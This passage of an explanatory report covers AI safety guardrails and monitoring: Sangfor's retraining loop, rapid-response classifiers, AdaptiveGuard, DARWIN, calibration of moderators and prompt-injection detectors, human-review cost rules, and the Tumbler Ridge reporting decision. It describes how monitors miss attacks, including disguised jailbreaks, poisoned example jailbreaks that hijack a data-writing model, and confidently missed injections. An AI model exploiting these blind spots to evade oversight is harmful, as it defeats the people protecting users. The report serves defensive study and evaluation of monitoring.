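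Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system. Their work led to improvements and showed that the system could catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people often tried variations of the same jailbreak from different accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

The false-positive rate in the main comparison was 1.47%. At that rate, a system handling ten million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 147,000 of them. Misuse is probably also much rarer in real traffic than in the simulation, and the system's advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless conversations. A provider could send flagged conversations to human reviewers instead of refusing them, but reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 900 people.

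## Sangfor's guardrail: from a missed attack to a retrained model

When people discover misuse that a monitor missed, as Anthropic's staff did with Clio, someone still has to train the monitor to recognise it. Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, has automated most of this work. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Sangfor, describe the system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Since April 2026 the system has been Sangfor's main way of updating the guardrail it sells to businesses that run language models.

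The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It labels each exchange harmful or harmless, identifies the kind of harm and gives a reason. Before the new system, Sangfor's blue team (the staff who defend its products) discovered each new attack, analysts assessed it, annotators labeled fresh data, and engineers retrained the model. This took between a few days and a couple of weeks per threat, and the team could handle at most three or four a month.

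### Rapid response, 2024

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed repairing guardrails quickly as an alternative to building one that nobody can get past. They started with one successful example of each of six known jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per method, each imitating the example but asking for a different harmful thing. The researchers trained a prompt classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.

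Attacks using the same methods then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions that the classifier had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. When the researchers trained on repeated copies of the original examples rather than variants of them, 12% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants.

Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, for instance through human review. They also warned that rapid response is not enough on its own if a single answer can do great harm, or if attackers exploit a jailbreak before the developer learns of it.

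Their experiment used a fixed set of attacks, but real attacks change from month to month. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023 to test whether a detector keeps up with these changes. Sangfor's system goes further by responding to threats that the company's guardrail has missed in customers' traffic.

### What starts a round of retraining

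Sangfor retrains the guardrail for new jailbreak techniques, such as requests written in classical Chinese, and for harms that its training data didn't cover, such as help with gambling. The blue team collects new techniques from customers' reports, its own red-teaming, research papers and security forums. Sangfor learns about the missing harms mainly from customers. For example, a bank might notice that the guardrail lets gambling requests through.

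People then confirm the failure and, for retraining, supply at least 30 examples, a description of the threat and a rule for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. In the gambling case, a text is harmful if it coaches people to bet, helps them cheat or encourages them to gamble. Research on gambling and warnings against it are harmless, even if they use the same words. This work takes about two hours.

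The system also searches for harms that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation into an embedding, as Clio does with its summaries, and calculates a novelty score:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ (1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x*′)))

- *x* is the new conversation, and φ(*x*) is its embedding.
- *x*′ stands for each of the *k* training examples closest to *x*, and the sum runs over all of them. Sangfor uses *k* = 10.
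- cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they differ.

If the ten closest training examples have an average similarity of 0.6 to the new conversation, its score is 0.4. To set the threshold, the system scores every training example against the others and finds the score that only 1% of them exceed. It keeps live conversations that score above the threshold and groups similar ones. Once a group has 30 conversations, it goes to the blue team, which decides whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

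The 30-member rule keeps one-off oddities out of the queue. Even if live traffic looked like the training data, 1% of it would exceed the threshold, or 100,000 conversations a day at a service handling ten million. But the rule also hides an attacker who needs only a few conversations, as Clio's minimum group size does.

The score may also miss harms that closely resemble everyday conversation. One threat Sangfor dealt with was misinformation about which country a territory belongs to. An example in the paper asks about hot pot in Chongqing, a Chinese city, as if it were in South Korea. The question's embedding could easily lie close to those of ordinary food questions. Ming and colleagues do not report how many threats the novelty score found, so its contribution is unknown.

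### Writing and checking the examples

Language models use the evidence to write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful. For most threats, they write equal numbers in Chinese and English. Sangfor uses three models from different companies, partly because any one may refuse some requests.

For a new jailbreak technique, the system identifies the features of the disguise and applies them to requests from a stored collection of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. The guardrail can then learn to recognise the disguise across ten categories of harm. For a new kind of harm, the models write requests similar to the examples but on varied topics within that category.

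The harmless samples are meant to stop the guardrail from relying on superficial clues. Harmless questions in classical Chinese train it not to block text for its style alone. When the harm is bad advice about gas leaks, the harmless samples give good advice about them, so the guardrail can't simply learn to flag the subject.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that such samples help. In *DARWIN*, they trained a guardrail on disguised attacks and on harmless prompts disguised in the same way. It let through 80% of the harmless prompts in a test designed to provoke wrongful refusals. It let through 59% when the harmless training prompts were left undisguised, and 25% when there were none.

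Sangfor's system then checks that each sample has the right format and that its label fits the rule the blue team wrote. It also checks the batch as a whole. For instance, a batch for a new jailbreak must cover all ten categories of harm, and 20% to 30% of its harmless samples must be close to the boundary. Samples that fail go back for repair.

### Training on the deployed model's errors

The system next runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each remaining sample. A sample counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. All other samples are easy. The system keeps every hard sample but only some of the easy ones:

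samples kept for a label = *H* + min(*ρH*, *E*)

Here *H* and *E* are the numbers of hard and easy samples with that label. The factor *ρ* is 0.5 for the label the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other.

Suppose the guardrail tends to miss a new threat, so that 1,200 of the 2,000 harmful samples are hard but only 400 of the 2,000 harmless ones are. The system keeps all the hard samples, plus 300 easy harmful ones and 200 easy harmless ones. Training on the hard samples alone would give the guardrail three harmful samples for each harmless one, which might make it flag too much. Adding the easy samples lowers the ratio to 2.5 to 1 and also trains the guardrail on cases it already handles well.

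This selection matters more for some threats than for others. In the gambling test, the guardrail wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases with the usual factors and 8.0% with the two factors swapped. In the role-play test, swapping them made little difference. In both tests, training on the full batch worked about as well as training on the selected samples. The main benefit of the selection is therefore a smaller training set, which also reduces the data used in later rounds because they reuse the same samples.

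### The release rule

The system trains a new guardrail from the original base model on all the data it has kept so far, then measures its F1 score on the new threat. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of harmful items flagged, *FP* the number of harmless items flagged, and *FN* the number of harmful items missed. Sangfor multiplies the result by 100.

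The gambling test had 357 harmful and 399 harmless cases. The rates in the paper imply that the original guardrail caught 152 of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 71 harmless ones. Its precision was therefore 68%, its recall 43% and its F1 about 52. The retrained guardrail caught 353 and wrongly flagged six, which gives an F1 of almost 99.

| F1 after training | What happens next |
|---|---|
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Sangfor releases the new version |
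| Below 90 on the new threat | The system writes new samples and tries again |
| Anything else | The system adds a corrective stage of training and repeats the test |

The corrective stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct labels and here penalizes missed harms more than false alarms. Two of the six rounds described in detail needed this stage, which raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65 on classical Chinese and from 93.46 to 98.44 on role-play. If the model fails on a threat twice, the blue team takes over. Ming and colleagues also mention a release review but do not describe it.

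The 5-point limit applies only to the drop from one version to the next, so a guardrail could lose four points on an old threat in each of three rounds, 12 in total, without breaking the rule. This did not happen in the published rounds.

### Two months in production

A round takes about 16 hours, made up of two hours of human work and about five hours to write the samples, three to check them and six to train the model. The corrective stage brings the total to 24. The blue team's manual method took 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues claim a reduction to roughly a fifth of the time, which fits the slowest manual cases, but 16 hours is two fifths of the fastest. The 16 hours also exclude any time attackers spent using a technique before anyone reported it.

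Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of the 15 threats that required an update. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training). The models that write the training samples are weak in such languages, so the samples were poor and the blue team had to take over. The same problem may recur with any subject on which these models are weak.

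The success rate of 14 out of 15 covers only threats that someone had found, so it indicates how well Sangfor repairs known gaps but not how many undiscovered gaps the guardrail had.

The largest published gain was on misinformation about territory, where F1 rose from 21.56 to 98.98. The final version scored slightly higher than the original on five of six public benchmarks of general safety and slightly lower on the sixth. The researchers repeated the whole sequence with three other base models, of two to eight billion parameters, and found similar gains.

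Sangfor ran these tests on its own product, although it has published nine test sets that outsiders can use. Three of them contain only harmful prompts, which Sangfor took from published attacks or produced with published methods. There can be no false positives without harmless prompts, so precision is always 100% on these sets and F1 is higher than recall. The final version's F1 scores of 94.03, 97.08 and 92.36 mean it caught about 89%, 94% and 86% of the attacks.

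The six main test sets don't reflect ordinary traffic either. Nearly half of the gambling set was harmful, for instance. If one in 10,000 exchanges asked for help with gambling, and the guardrail wrongly flagged 1.5% of the rest, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is presumably much lower, because the harmless test cases were unusually confusing, but the paper doesn't report it.

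Sangfor's guardrail also outscored rival models on the new threats, but it had trained on those threats and most of the rivals had not. Some of the gap may also come from different rules about what is harmful. Sangfor's categories follow the requirements of the country where the product runs and include damage to the nation's reputation. A foreign guardrail that allows a false statement about Chinese territory may be working as its designers intended. Retraining teaches the guardrail whatever rule is applied by the people who confirm the threats.

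All of this applies to single requests and single exchanges, which make up most of Sangfor's traffic. The system can't yet learn from harm that develops over a longer conversation.

### AdaptiveGuard: retraining without confirmation

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, removed the human step. They developed their guardrail with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. Whenever the guardrail receives a sufficiently unusual prompt, it starts an update. It measures how unusual a prompt is with the Mahalanobis distance:

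*d*(*x*) = √((*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*))

- *f*(*x*) is the guardrail's internal representation of the prompt, as a list of numbers.
- *μ* is the average representation of the safe training prompts, or of the unsafe ones.
- Σ records how much the training prompts vary and how their features vary together. Dividing by it makes a deviation count for more in a direction where ordinary prompts differ little.

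The guardrail calculates the distance to both averages. If even the shorter distance exceeds a threshold, it treats the prompt as unfamiliar.

In tests on ten types of disguised attack, the detector found 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of its detections were correct. The guardrail then typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance on a new type of attack.

But about half of the prompts in the detection test were attacks. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3.5% of familiar prompts. If one live prompt in 1,000 were a disguised attack, about 36 harmless prompts would trigger an update for every attack that triggered one. Yang and colleagues ran their updates only on attacks the detector had correctly identified, so their results don't show how those harmless prompts would affect the guardrail.

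The tests also did not include new harms in ordinary wording. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on such harms, its detector never flagged misinformation about territory or physical dangers, so the guardrail never adapted to either. Its F1 on the territory test was only 18.80. The detector did flag some of the material on gambling, another new subject. Its success depends on how much the new material resembles the old, as the work on learning from familiar examples predicts.

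### Learning only from what people notice

Retraining on reviewed cases creates a selection bias, because only items that someone flagged or reported have labels. A guardrail can keep improving on those items while still missing an attack that nobody has noticed.

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) distinguishes between labels missing by chance, labels missing for reasons that depend on recorded features, and labels missing for reasons that depend on the label itself. Labels for the attacks a monitor misses can belong to the last group, since a user who obtains a harmful answer has little reason to report it.

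When the chance of review is known, an operator can correct for the bias by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be reviewed:

estimated misses = Σ 1/*π*

The sum runs over the harmful items that reviewers find among unflagged traffic, and *π* is each item's probability of being chosen for review. If unflagged items have no chance of review, *π* is zero and the method fails, so the operator has to read some of them at random.

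At the hypothetical service with ten million exchanges a day, reviewers who read 5,000 random unflagged exchanges a day would find about six harmful ones in a month once the new jailbreak had spread. Since each exchange has a one in 2,000 chance of review, finding six suggests that the monitor missed about 12,000, or 400 a day. The 95% range is about 150 to 870 a day, and even the low end would show a serious gap in the monitor. Random review is an inefficient way to collect training examples, but it can measure how many harmful exchanges reports and flags miss.

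Sangfor collects reports from several sources and looks for unfamiliar groups in its traffic. Both methods broaden what people see, but neither produces a random sample, so they don't allow this kind of estimate.

Training data that a model writes can add another bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a growing set of images, including some it had labelled itself. The classifier's bias in how often it answered "dog" grew more when it had labelled a larger share of the images. Sangfor limits this risk because its guardrail helps choose the training samples but doesn't label them. The samples still depend on how other language models represent the threat, so if those models leave out one version of it, the training data will probably lack examples of that version.

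### Poisoned examples

An attacker who knows that a guardrail learns from its traffic can try to make it learn something false. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, notes that attackers can therefore target the training data as well.

The danger extends to rapid response. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes attacks that plant instructions in the example jailbreaks to hijack the model that writes the variants. One version aims to make the retrained guardrail flag harmless prompts on a chosen subject, such as law. When the researchers had a language model inspect the examples first, it missed 18.5% of the tampered ones in one format and 24.1% in another.

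Sangfor relies on human confirmation to keep bad examples out of the training data. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that this step has a drawback, but say they keep it deliberately because it makes the loop "hard to poison". Someone could create a suspicious-looking group by sending 30 similar messages, but the blue team would still have to accept it as a genuine threat before any training began.

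Human review makes sense here because one wrong decision could spread through thousands of generated samples, and 30 examples are few enough to read carefully. But the paper reports no test with poisoned examples, so nobody knows how often they would deceive the blue team. Reviewers may also miss tampering designed to influence the model that writes the samples.

### Forgetting old threats

Training a model on new attacks can make it worse at what it previously did well, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of updating AdaptiveGuard. One changed all its parameters, and the other trained a small set of added parameters without changing the originals. AdaptiveGuard learned to detect the new attacks almost perfectly with both methods, but its median F1 on familiar prompts was 80 after the full update and 85 when only the added parameters were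 trained.

Sangfor changes all the parameters but avoids much of the problem by including the old data in every round. It also starts each round from the base model, so it can discard a bad version without affecting later ones. After the classical Chinese round, F1 on that threat stayed above 95 in all five later versions.

The release rule covers earlier threats but not general safety benchmarks, which Ming and colleagues tracked separately. The score on one of these benchmarks fell from 77.75 to 73.76 in the gambling round and later recovered to 76.76. Adding such benchmarks to the rule would better protect against losses on subjects outside the recent rounds.

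### Attacks the defender generates

Sangfor retrains its guardrail after a failure, while DARWIN, which Qi and colleagues developed at Zhejiang University and elsewhere, searches for failures to train on. An automated attacker looks for ways to disguise prompts so that they get past the current guardrail. The guardrail trains on the disguised prompts, and the attacker then tries again. The training also includes the original prompts, to preserve the guardrail's performance on ordinary requests.

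The resulting guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public benchmarks, compared with 89.0% for the best rival. Continuing the contest seems to help, because a guardrail trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker caught only 89.6%.

A stricter test used families of attack that the researchers had kept out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guardrail and still succeeded 26% of the time against a later one. The drop shows that the guardrail had learned something general about disguises.

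DARWIN can find weaknesses before they harm customers, without anyone having to report an attack. However, its attacker disguises harmful requests from an existing collection, so it mainly explores new forms of known harms. It would probably have missed the gambling requests that Sangfor's guardrail let through, because those used no disguise.

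## Deciding which outputs a person should check

Sangfor's blue team needs only about 30 confirmed examples to retrain its guardrail, but someone has to find them. Operators also want people to catch individual mistakes before they do damage. Reviewers should check the outputs where a review is likely to prevent the largest loss.

### The cost rule

An operator who wants to keep expected costs down should have a person check an output when

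(*p* − *h*) × *C* > *r*

- *p* is the chance that the machine's output is wrong.
- *h* is the chance that it is still wrong after a person has checked it.
- *C* is the cost of an error.
- *r* is the cost of a review.

A review is worthwhile when the expected loss with it, *hC* plus the cost of the review, is less than the expected loss without it, *pC*.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are wrong, and human review reduces that to 0.5%. Each review takes three minutes at $40 an hour, so it costs $2. Reviewing an output prevents an expected loss of $2.50 if an error costs $500, but only 25 cents if an error costs $50. Review breaks even when an error costs $400.

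The reviewer's error rate, *h*, matters as much as the machine's, *p*. If the two are equal, a review wastes money however much an error costs. Trials that measure how often doctors and programmers miss a machine's errors are therefore useful here.

The rule leaves out delay. If holding the output costs another $1 in lost time, the $500 case no longer justifies a review, and in an emergency ward the wait could do more harm than the error. The rule also uses averages, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 million counts the same as a certain loss of $500, even though the larger loss would bankrupt most companies. Some errors also cause harm that money can't undo, such as a death.

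Harm to third parties is easy to undercount. A wrong dose may cost a software supplier only a $50 refund but seriously injure the patient, so a supplier that enters only its own losses for *C* will review too few outputs. The rule also omits the value of what reviewers learn. A review that exposes a new attack may let the operator block thousands of later attempts, but under the rule it counts as preventing a single error. Some laws, including the EU AI Act for certain uses, require human oversight regardless of the calculation.

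### Predicting which decisions are wrong

Some outputs can be worth reviewing even when the average error rate is too low to justify reviewing them all. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten errors on average, each error costs $50, and each review costs $2. Reviewing every output would cost $2,000 and prevent an expected loss of $500. But if 100 of the outputs each have a 5.5% chance of being wrong and the other 900 each have a 0.5% chance, reviewing only those 100 would cost $200 and prevent an expected loss of $275.

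In selective classification, the machine decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. In Microsoft's abuse monitoring, for example, an employee takes over when a language model's confidence is low.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a language-model moderator is wrong. The moderator answers each question about a text or video with a single digit, which means no, yes, not enough evidence, or not covered clearly by the policy. The second model then uses four kinds of information:

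- Token probabilities, such as the probability of the moderator's preferred answer and its lead over the next one.
- Entropy, which measures how widely the moderator spreads its probability over the possible answers: *H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when two are equally likely.
- The moderator's own statement of its confidence, from 0 to 100.
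- Its stated reason for uncertainty, if any. An operator can send cases with poor evidence to senior reviewers and treat unclear policy as a reason to rewrite the policy.

The second model is a ridge regression, which adds up these inputs with learned weights and penalizes large weights to avoid fitting the training data too closely. The researchers convert the result into a probability that the moderator is right and escalate the decision to a person if that probability is too low.

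The experiments covered nine moderators from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, each tested on one or both of two datasets. One dataset contained 1,680 English texts and the other 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The baselines either escalated on a single signal (the top probability, its lead over the next most likely answer, or entropy) or never escalated.

When GPT-4o-mini moderated texts, the second model ranked a random correct decision above a random wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the best single signal. It escalated 148 decisions instead of 331. Its reported cost was $38, compared with $132 for the cheapest single signal and $127 for trusting every decision, so escalating on a single signal was more expensive than having no reviewers. On videos, the second model cost $22, compared with $37 for the cheapest single signal and $42 for trusting every decision.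 But when Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 moderated videos, it saved nothing over the best single signal.

The savings over having no reviewers are probably much smaller than these figures suggest. The cost formula adds the cost of missed errors to the cost of reviews, then subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches. The missed errors already exclude the caught ones, so the formula counts the benefit of catching them twice.

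The text test contained 150 of GPT-4o-mini's errors, and the published scores imply that the second model caught about 105 of them. Bachar and colleagues count each review as 0.64 of an error, so 148 reviews count as 95 errors. Adding the 45 missed errors gives a total of about 140, only 7% less than the 150 that would get through without reviewers. The total for the best single signal is about 245. The second model is still much better than the simple signals at choosing what to escalate.

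The cost rule explains why the saving is so small. Bachar and colleagues assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so *h* is zero and a review is worthwhile only if the moderator has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the same 148 reviews would cut the total cost from 150 to about 60. The researchers acknowledge that real costs vary with the error's severity and the reviewer's expertise.

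### How far to trust a moderator's confidence

To apply the cost rule, an operator needs an accurate value of *p* for each output. A moderator has good calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group decisions by confidence and find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct decisions in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

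Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured this on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, with harmful and harmless items in roughly equal numbers. The results for four of the six general-purpose models show how differently moderators can fail:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Error rate | Error rate left after people review the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
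| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |

The last column gives the error rate among the decisions that remain automated. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.368, and flagged 85% of harmless items.

All six models were overconfident, which leads to too few reviews under the cost rule. Suppose an error costs $500 and a moderator is 99.5% confident in a group of decisions but right about only 95% of them. Based on that confidence, a review would appear to prevent no loss, but it would actually prevent an expected loss of $22.50.

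Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides the moderator's logit (the score from which it calculates a probability) by a constant that researchers fit on labelled examples. With a constant of 2.7, a logit of 4 falls to about 1.5, and the probability falls from 98% to 81%. The best constants in Hu's tests ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and they reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

The correction changes neither the decisions nor their order from least to most confident. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can give them the least confident decisions, so only the order matters. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same ECE, but OLMo's confidence was much less useful for finding its errors. After people had reviewed half of OLMo's decisions, a quarter of the rest were still wrong.

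Which outputs people should check also depends on the kind of mistake the monitor makes. Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes were mostly harmless items that it flagged, so reviewers who read the flagged items would find many of them. OLMo's were mostly harmful items that it passed, so reviewers who read only the flagged items would never see the 54% of harmful items it missed.

Hu compares moderators with a formula for the average cost of their errors:

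*R* = (1 − *π*) × *FA* + *πλ* × *Miss*

Here *π* is the share of items that are harmful, *FA* and *Miss* are the error rates in the second and third columns of the table, and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1% of items are harmful and the two errors are equally bad, OLMo's average loss is 0.10 and Qwen2.5-32B's is 0.19. Qwen has the lower average loss once a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold that seems easy to meet for requests about weapons.

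Four specialised guard models had better calibration than the general-purpose models, with an average expected calibration error of 0.13 compared with 0.205 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data. But one of them, Llama Guard 3, missed 34.5% of harmful items, and another, ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

Most of these models are small and no longer recent, and half of the test set is harmful, unlike ordinary traffic, so the exact figures won't carry over to a large service. Results from newer guard models support the finding that an accurate guard can still be poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards they tested, but their confidence scores were less reliable. Their own guard compares how well the labels "safe" and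 "unsafe" each explain the whole text, instead of predicting a label directly. Its ECE averaged 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, and it made fewer errors with over 90% confidence.

### Confident mistakes on new attacks

Better calibration on familiar examples may not help with a novel attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors for prompt injection. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in one public dataset, then kept it there while testing other kinds of attack.

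The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Whenever there were enough misses to measure, the detectors rated the missed attacks, on average, at least 99% likely to be harmless. This is partly because an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the average scores of the missed attacks were lower still, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007.

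An overall calibration score can conceal confidently missed attacks. On one set of documents, a detector called Prompt-Guard-2 had a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 overall, but its ECE on the attacks alone was 0.907. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so the large error on them raised the overall ECE only slightly. Biswas proves that *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* items can add at most *m*/*N* to the overall ECE, so 100 missed attacks among ten million exchanges can add at most 0.00001.

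Prompt-Guard-2 still flagged 47 of the 60 attacks because its threshold was very low. But an operator who read its scores as probabilities would misjudge which documents needed human review. Suppose a detector gives a real attack a 0.2% probability of being an attack. The cost rule then sets *p* to 0.2%, which is below the reviewer's error rate of 0.5%, so it never recommends a review, even if the attack could cost a billion dollars. Sending people the cases with the least confident scores doesn't help either, because 0.2% is a confident score.

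Biswas also reset the threshold using harmless documents of the same type as those carrying the attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detectors missed 68% to 100% of attacks. He tested only three small detectors on documents from a single source, so other monitors may do better. But his findings are consistent with the theoretical results on learning from familiar examples.

An operator could instead get the estimate of *p* from a separate model. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models on 12 datasets to predict whether a guardrail's decision was right, then tested them on a thirteenth, repeating this until each dataset had served as the test. Among the models that gave probabilities, even the best had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206, so those probabilities are too poorly calibrated to use in the cost rule.

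The models were more useful for ranking decisions by reliability. With the best combination of model and guardrail, the 20% of decisions rated most reliable were right about 37 percentage points more often than the 20% rated least reliable. This ranking could help an operator decide what to escalate. However, the results varied a lot between datasets, and some of the guardrails' errors were missed by every model.

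### Reading unflagged traffic at random

Random checks avoid the problem because they ignore the monitor's score. Even when reviewers find nothing harmful, a random sample puts an upper limit on how much the monitor might be missing. If a share *q* of unflagged items is harmful, the chance that *n* random items are all harmless is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻*qn*

This falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3, so after *n* clean samples the operator can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*.

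The upper limit on the rate of missed harm is loose when harms are rare. With 10,000 clean samples, it is 0.03%, or 300 harmful items per million. At the hypothetical service with ten million exchanges a day, the monitor could be missing 3,000 harmful exchanges a day, thirty times the number the service normally receives. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require three million clean samples, or 150,000 hours of reading at three minutes per sample.

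Random checks are better at revealing large failures. Once the new jailbreak produces 400 undetected harmful exchanges a day, a team reading 5,000 unflagged exchanges a day has a 95% chance of finding at least one within 15 days. By then the jailbreak will have worked about 6,000 times.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful item they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for 10,000 clean samples rises from 300 to 375 per million. The limit also applies only to the period the sample came from, so a clean sample from last month is no evidence about an attack that started yesterday.

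People are not allowed to read some traffic, such as that of customers for whom Microsoft has turned off human review. Faulkner and colleagues note that privacy policies and contracts can forbid this review, and that major platforms also offer arrangements in which the provider keeps no data. Finding no problems in a sample of other customers' traffic is weak evidence about these customers, because their users and attackers may be different. Faulkner and colleagues developed their method for cases where software is allowed to examine an exchange but a person is not.

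### Checking more where the stakes are higher

An operator can make better use of the same reviewers by sampling some groups of traffic more heavily than others. If the monitor's miss rate is likely to be similar in every group, the standard statistical method is to divide the reviews in proportion to each group's number of exchanges multiplied by the harm an error there would cause. This gives the most precise estimate of the total harm from missed items.

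Suppose 100,000 of the ten million daily exchanges come from high-stakes settings, such as hospitals or assistants that can operate machinery, and an error there does 100 times as much harm as elsewhere. Multiplying the number of exchanges by the harm per error gives almost the same result for both groups, so each gets about half of the 5,000 daily reviews. A high-stakes exchange then has a one in 40 chance of review, and any other exchange has about a one in 4,000 chance. With uniform sampling, every exchange would have a one in 2,000 chance.

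If all 400 exchanges using the new jailbreak were in high-stakes settings, reviewers would find about ten a day, compared with one every five days under uniform sampling. If they were all elsewhere, reviewers would find about one every ten days. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator has to count each harmful item found in a high-stakes setting as 40 and each one found elsewhere as about 4,000.

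The sampling rate can also vary with the monitor's confidence, as long as people still check some confident decisions. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared an automated judge of harmful replies with human checkers on the output of 12 models. The judge's average confidence correlated only weakly (0.31) with how well it agreed with people, and with so few models this could easily be chance. The paper recommends that people check at least 10% of replies in safety tests of small models, spread across the models and the judge's levels of confidence. Checking 10% is manageable in a test with a few thousand replies, but it would mean a million reviews a day at the hypothetical service.

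The operator should decide which outputs are high-stakes using facts that an attacker can't easily change by rewording a prompt, such as which customer is using the system and what the model can control. If the monitor's harm score determined the stakes, a new attack that fooled the monitor would be in the group that people check least.

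## The Tumbler Ridge account: a flagged user and the reviewers' decision

Reviewers can make the wrong decision even when the right case reaches them. In June 2025 one of OpenAI's monitors flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

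The monitor had worked as intended, and people had read what it flagged. OpenAI's next step depended on its rule for when a banned user is dangerous enough to report.

### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI gave its account of the case sixteen days after the shooting, in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. They banned the account for breaking the policy, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral.

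To decide on a ban, a reviewer compares what the user typed with a written policy. Deciding on a referral is much harder because the reviewer has to predict what the user will do in the physical world, often knowing nothing about the person's home, health or access to weapons.

About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on the same report, adds that other employees doubted whether the case met the standard for involving the police.

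In the Journal's account, about a dozen employees took part in the discussion and only some of them wanted to call the police. Some later accounts omit this distinction. The mother of a girl who survived with severe injuries wrote that 12 employees had "advocated to contact Canadian authorities", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026).

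According to Claims Journal (2026), survivors and witnesses who sued OpenAI in September allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral, that company leaders vetoed it, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the company denies the claims.

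If the reviewers applied the rule and concluded that the case did not meet it, the rule needs changing. If they recommended a referral and executives overruled them, better criteria might have made no difference, and the company needs to change who has the final say. O'Leary's letter deals only with the criteria. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are seeking all of OpenAI's internal documents about the decision. Those documents could show which account is right.

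### "Credible and imminent"

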